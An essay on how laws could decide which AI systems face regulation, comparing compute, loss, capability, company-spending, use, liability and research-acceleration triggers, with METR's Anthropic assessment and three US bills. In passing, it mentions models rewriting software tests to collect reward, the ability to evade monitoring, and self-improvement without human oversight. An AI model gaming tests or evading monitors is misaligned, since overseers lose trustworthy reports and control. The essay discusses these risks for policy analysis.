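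The scores come from the internal index of a company that competes with OpenAI, but OpenAI's own data support the same conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, though nobody would call those models equally capable.

Kaplan also objects that a developer can easily make its loss look worse, for instance by changing how it trains the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has an infinite loss on any text containing one, but it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but would find it harder to judge a company that had switched to a training objective other than predicting the next token,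 perhaps for good scientific reasons. A new paradigm could also use a different objective, and the small firm's learner might have no loss comparable to GPT-4's.

Comparison is difficult even now. Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own code, so only the shapes of their loss curves are comparable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily make a shared dataset.

The last objection is that companies barred from improving pretraining will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of models departing from what people intended. 凤凰网's report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) says that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A faulty environment might reward a model for passing a software test without checking whether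 the model had rewritten the test. The mechanism is plausible, but outsiders can't examine Anthropic's evidence.

Larsen and colleagues accept much of this criticism but still favour a limit on loss, because even an incomplete limit would slow development somewhat and could be extended. They worry more about algorithms that companies discover while the limit is in force but don't use. A company that broke the agreement, or someone who stole the algorithms, could apply them all at once and catch up quickly.

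Kaplan would replace the single number with three measurements: general capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Faisal reports that outside auditors working inside the companies would check them. These measurements suit unfamiliar systems better because none depends on a model having learned by predicting text, but they would take much more work than reading a model's loss.

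### The company instead of the model

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues for regulating companies rather than models. Developers update a model's weights almost weekly, reasoning systems fell outside thresholds that lawmakers had designed for pretraining, and continual learning could make it hard to say what "the model" is. A company is a more durable legal concept. Regulating the company could cover all its models, including those it uses only internally, along with its security and research practices.

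A trigger based on a company's finances works whether the company uses ordinary chips or quantum computers, and an accountant can check it. Research spending is probably a better measure than revenue, because a laboratory might work for years on a dangerous system before it sells anything. The law would have to count a whole corporate group together, or a company could divide its research among subsidiaries. It would also need a rule for chip purchases, which a company may record as an investment instead of a research cost.

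Kaplan's disclosure about compute strengthens the argument. According to 凤凰网, some of the 2026 Claude models that advanced the frontier were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. California requires developers to publish a report on each new model above that threshold, so the requirement would probably not apply to these models, although their developer is among the most important in the world.

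A company trigger misses the 30-person firm. Ball answers that new abilities are likely to appear first at the few leading companies, which gives society a preview of what everyone else will soon have. Ball also estimates that an expensive capability becomes about ten times cheaper within roughly a year, so the preview may be short. There might be no preview if the new paradigm began outside those companies.

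*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives some evidence that it could. The paper lists 36 pretraining improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used in the experiments that introduced them. About half of the improvements would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with only eight modern chips. The experiments that introduced the transformer used about 4 × 10^19 operations, 1/2,500 of what the small firm has.

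These figures cover only published successes, so they leave out failed experiments and most of the later work of making an idea succeed at scale. A clever improvement is also far from a finished general learner. Among the improvements that needed substantial compute, the amount needed was growing about 2.5-fold a year, which favours large companies. But Barnett's results make it risky to assume that only a big budget can produce a new method.

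### Uses and harms

Chemical weapons law has a trigger based on intended use, and that trigger has survived changes in technology. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, treats any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as medicine, and its type and amount fit that purpose. The Novichok nerve agent that attackers used in Salisbury, England, in 2018 was not on the treaty's lists of chemicals, but this general rule already prohibited it. Governments agreed to add the Novichok family to the lists the following year.

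A similar rule could apply to the quantum chemistry service. Anyone who sells predictions of how poisonous new molecules are would have to check its customers, keep records and refuse suspicious requests. The duty would be the same if the predictions came from a neural network or from human chemists, so nobody would have to decide whether the service counted as AI or how many operations to count for each quantum gate.

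Use triggers depend on lawmakers being able to name a use. They suit the chemistry service and the credit scorer, but do little to cover the general learner until a customer applies it to a task, and criminals will not declare criminal uses. Ball does not oppose rules on use, but thinks they easily become onerous because every industry may get its own, and that even well-designed ones are insufficient for the most advanced systems.

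Liability law doesn't need a list of the kinds of AI it covers. If a system injures somebody, the victim can sue the company responsible, whatever hardware the system runs on. The company usually knows more about its product than any official does, and the prospect of paying damages gives it a reason to use that knowledge.

That reason is weakest for the largest harms. Suppose the small firm is worth $20 million and its learner has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected damage is $10 million. But the firm can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is

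0.001 × $20 million = $20,000,

and on purely financial grounds it would spend no more than that on prevention. Compulsory insurance could help, as American law has required of nuclear plant operators since 1957. At the same odds, cover for only $500 million would cost at least $500,000 a year, about seven times what it cost to train the learner.

Victims must also show who caused the harm. This would be hard with 10,000 agents if one company supplied the models, another wrote the software that coordinates the agents, and a customer chose the goal. A law could make all three liable and let them divide the damages among themselves, but suppliers who had been careful would then help pay for harm caused by a customer's carelessness.

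Ball would protect developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse if they volunteered for certification and met a higher standard of care. Government-authorised private bodies would do the certifying. The offer is attractive to a large company with a lot to lose, but the small firm, which would expect to lose $20,000, has little reason to volunteer.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Duties could also begin when AI does much of the work of building better AI. Kaplan wants above all to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. This trigger need not mention hardware or learning methods, and it covers a development that affects how quickly every other AI rule goes out of date.

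A law would have to distinguish between the share of research that AI does and the resulting increase in speed. Suppose writing code takes up 30% of a research team's time, and AI does 80% of the coding almost instantly. The speed-up is then

1 / (1 − 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 1.3.

The company could truthfully announce that AI wrote 80% of its code when research was only about 30% faster. AI would have to take over half of all the work to double the speed of research in this way.

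The best outside measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

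METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was Anthropic's capability index, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

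The doubling METR found came on top of an earlier near-doubling, since progress was already fast in the period it used for comparison. Epoch AI found that the best score on its own index began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024, shortly before reasoning models appeared.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the latest acceleration, implying that progress without AI's help would have run at about 1.2 times the old rate. The guess is very uncertain, and METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

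The public cannot check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter, but other experts could have examined it.

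Anthropic's reason has some merit, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could help rivals do the same. But a legal trigger based on this evidence would require a regulator that can see the evidence and courts that can hear disputes about it in private.

A disagreement over Anthropic's own threshold shows how hard enforcement would be. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version. There, the company put its central estimate just below two and considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but allowed that it might plausibly have passed two already. METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

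METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress because of what it expected from future models.

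Under a strict legal threshold of two, whether duties applied would have depended on the difference between 1.97 and 2.00, even though the plausible range ran from 1.3 to 3. It makes more sense to use the measure to decide when inspectors should visit. Surveying a company's employees cannot easily replace a visit. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

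METR compared Anthropic's rate of progress with the company's own past rate, but the small firm has only one product and so has no past rate to compare. If its learning system began improving its own design, the first measurement might come too late to be a warning.

### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three main proposals on advanced AI, which combine these triggers in different ways. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

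The FRONTIER Act originally had a company trigger. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced it in July, with Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), its duties varied with the size of the developer and included risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports. Its sponsors wanted to focus on the largest developers and the most advanced models. Trahan has since revised the proposal. Hashim and colleagues call the revised version the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. Unlike the July bill, it would not replace stronger state laws.

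Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would turn the Trump administration's present practice into a formal licensing system. Release is an easy trigger to recognise, but by itself it misses models that a company keeps for its own researchers.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, has the widest mix of measures. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see internal models, and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which comes close to regulating acceleration. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

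Hashim and colleagues describe these as the strongest AI bills so far, and for large language models that seems right. How much other AI they would cover depends on how each bill defines an advanced model or a covered developer. If the definition relied on high training compute, the chemistry service, the small firm's learner and the agent group could all fall outside the evaluations. A definition that the regulator could revise could more easily be extended to cover them.

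### The triggers compared

| Trigger | Quantum chemistry service | Small firm's general learner | Group of 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10^25 | Unclear how to count, probably missed | Missed by a factor of 100 | Missed, since each model is below the line |
| Pretraining loss | Missed, since it doesn't predict text | Missed if it learns in another way | Missed unless one of the models crosses the limit |
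| Measured capability | Covered if the test includes poisons | Covered if somebody tests it | Covered only if testers examine the whole group |
| Company size or research spending | Covered if the provider is large | Missed | Covered if a large company runs it |
| Use | Covered if the law lists toxicity prediction | Covered only once a customer has a listed use | Depends on the task |
| Harm | Covered after an injury, if victims can trace it | Covered, but the firm may be unable to pay | Covered, but blame is hard to divide |
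| AI-driven research speed-up | Missed | Covered only if it does AI research and somebody measures it | Covered if the group does AI research |

Measured capability is the only trigger that could cover all three before anyone is hurt, but each requires somebody to run the right test. The agent group is the easiest to overlook, because testing one agent tells an evaluator little about what thousands can do together. A single agent might be unable to break into a bank, but a group might succeed by trying 10,000 approaches at once and sharing whatever worked.

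A law's reach also depends on whether it requires all of its triggers or any one of them. California's heaviest duties apply only to companies with both high training compute and high revenue. This spares small companies, but it also exempts any company that misses just one condition. All three cases fail the compute condition. If meeting either condition were enough, the duties would cover a large provider of the chemistry service and a large company running the agents, but not the small firm.

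### Combinations and their costs

The easiest useful combination to administer is company spending plus a short list of dangerous uses, because officials could apply it using company accounts and product descriptions, without testing every system. It would cover the chemistry service because of its use and the agents because of the company's spending. It would miss the general learner, and would also miss the agents if a small customer had assembled them.

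Adding capability tests makes those gaps smaller. A law could do this in two steps, with broad and cheap triggers for notifying the regulator and a test to decide who faces strict duties. A developer would have to notify if it met any one of these conditions:

- its corporate group spends more than a set amount on AI research
- it trained a model above the compute threshold
- it sells predictions in a listed field, such as poisons or viruses
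- it offers the public a system that performs many kinds of task and keeps learning after release
- it runs more than a set number of agents on a shared goal.

Notification would require one form and a short automated test. Only systems that did worryingly well on the test would need a full evaluation, and the regulator could test whole groups of agents where that made sense. The fourth condition would cover the small firm without anyone having to decide whether its learner was AGI.

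The cost is easier to estimate than it looks. Suppose 500 developers notify in a year and 25 of them need a full evaluation. If each form takes an official half a day and each evaluation takes 30 working days, the total is

500 × 0.5 + 25 × 30 = 1,000 days,

or between four and five full-time staff.

Watching for research acceleration takes more staff time per company. METR's visit to Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. Visiting ten companies twice a year on that scale would take about 12 full-time people, a third as many as the EU's evaluation unit had in August 2026. They would have to understand AI research well enough to question the researchers, and the companies they inspect would probably offer them much higher salaries.

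Trials with novices would add to this. A trial with 100 people for one week each takes about two years of working time, not counting laboratory costs or analysis. A regulator could reserve these trials for systems that had already done well on cheaper tests.

The duties would burden companies too. For the small firm, a form and an automated test might take a few days. A full evaluation could take months and delay its product, and if the regulator required one every time the learner changed, the firm would probably have to stop the learning or close. Requiring a full evaluation only after a repeated automated test showed a large change would be easier on the firm, but would mean noticing some dangerous changes late.

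Two gaps would remain even if the regulator were well funded. A small firm that used its learner only internally would meet none of the five conditions, and requiring every company to report every internal program would produce more reports than the regulator could review. The regulator also might not hear from a customer who quietly connected agents from ten suppliers, since no supplier would see the whole group. Whistleblower protections and reports from cloud companies about unusually large groups of agents would help the regulator find some of these cases. Liability would apply to the rest, but only after the damage and only as far as the people responsible could pay.
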